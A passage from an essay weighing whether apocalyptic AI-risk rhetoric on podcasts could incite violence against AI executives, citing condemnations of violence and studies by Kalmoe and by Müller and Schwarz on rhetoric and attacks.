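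Unlike the moral objection, both of these replies depend on facts about the AI industry and public opinion that somebody could come to doubt. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, writes that such attacks "would be immoral even if [they] were effective". PauseAI says it exists because everyone, including Altman and his family, deserves to be safe. Doomers also have a particular reason for restraint, because a killing can't be undone and anyone whose P(doom) is 50% admits that the danger may well not be real.

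### The listeners who don't follow the reasoning

The critics' best answer is that some people will hear the warning but not the reasons for restraint. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay complained that the line about puppies doesn't address someone who thinks killing Altman would somehow help. If Ward is right about her client's psychosis, an explanation of how companies replace their executives is unlikely to have stopped him.

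The format of these shows makes this worse, because many people know an episode only from its title, and Shapira's case for a lawful treaty may come an hour in. Sherman's pessimism about whether campaigning works is also risky for a desperate person to hear.

PauseAI argues that peaceful groups reduce this risk, because the alternative to an organised movement is "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody urging restraint. Platformer similarly argues that people who expect to control AI companies through votes and laws are much less likely to turn to violence, and notes that OpenAI has fought such laws. This is plausible, but Moreno-Gama had found two groups that forbade talk of violence, and prosecutors say he attacked anyway. However, he sent only 34 messages in two years, so he was hardly part of a movement.

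### What do studies of rhetoric find?

Jordyn Abrams sides with the critics in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026), which opens with the trailer for a documentary by Daniel Roher, one of Sherman's guests that spring. Her article is an opinion piece, and the best research on this question is about other kinds of politics.

Before the 2010 American midterm elections, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe randomly assigned people to see one of two versions of a political advertisement. One version used mildly violent metaphors, such as fighting for a cause. Across three experiments, these increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities, especially young adults. This fits the critics' idea that words can affect a few listeners even if most are unmoved. But Kalmoe measured what people said they supported, and very few people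 who support violence in a survey ever commit any.

The economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found in a 2023 paper that after Donald Trump began running for president, his tweets about Muslims tended to come just before increases in anti-Muslim hate crime. News events might have caused both, so they used the fact that Trump tweeted more about Muslims on days when he played golf, which presumably has no other connection with hate crime, and they still found the link. This is fairly strong evidence that a public figure's words can contribute to attacks by strangers, though Trump had an enormous audience and was stirring up hostility to a group of people rather than fear of a technology.

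The same test would be hard to run on a podcast. If a show made one listener in 100,000 violent, it would produce ten attackers in an audience of a million, but an experiment with 10,000 people would most likely miss the effect. So the lack of a proven link is only weak reassurance.

If those studies are any guide, talk that turns a danger into a group of enemies is more likely to be a problem than the airstrike sentence that took up most of Shapira's debate, since no listener can order an airstrike. For Humanity, with its villains and its "Team Kill Us", has more of that talk. Sherman, who lost his job at the Center for AI Safety over a remark about attacks on laboratories, has spoken out against violence. But he could stop calling people villains without changing what he says about the risk.
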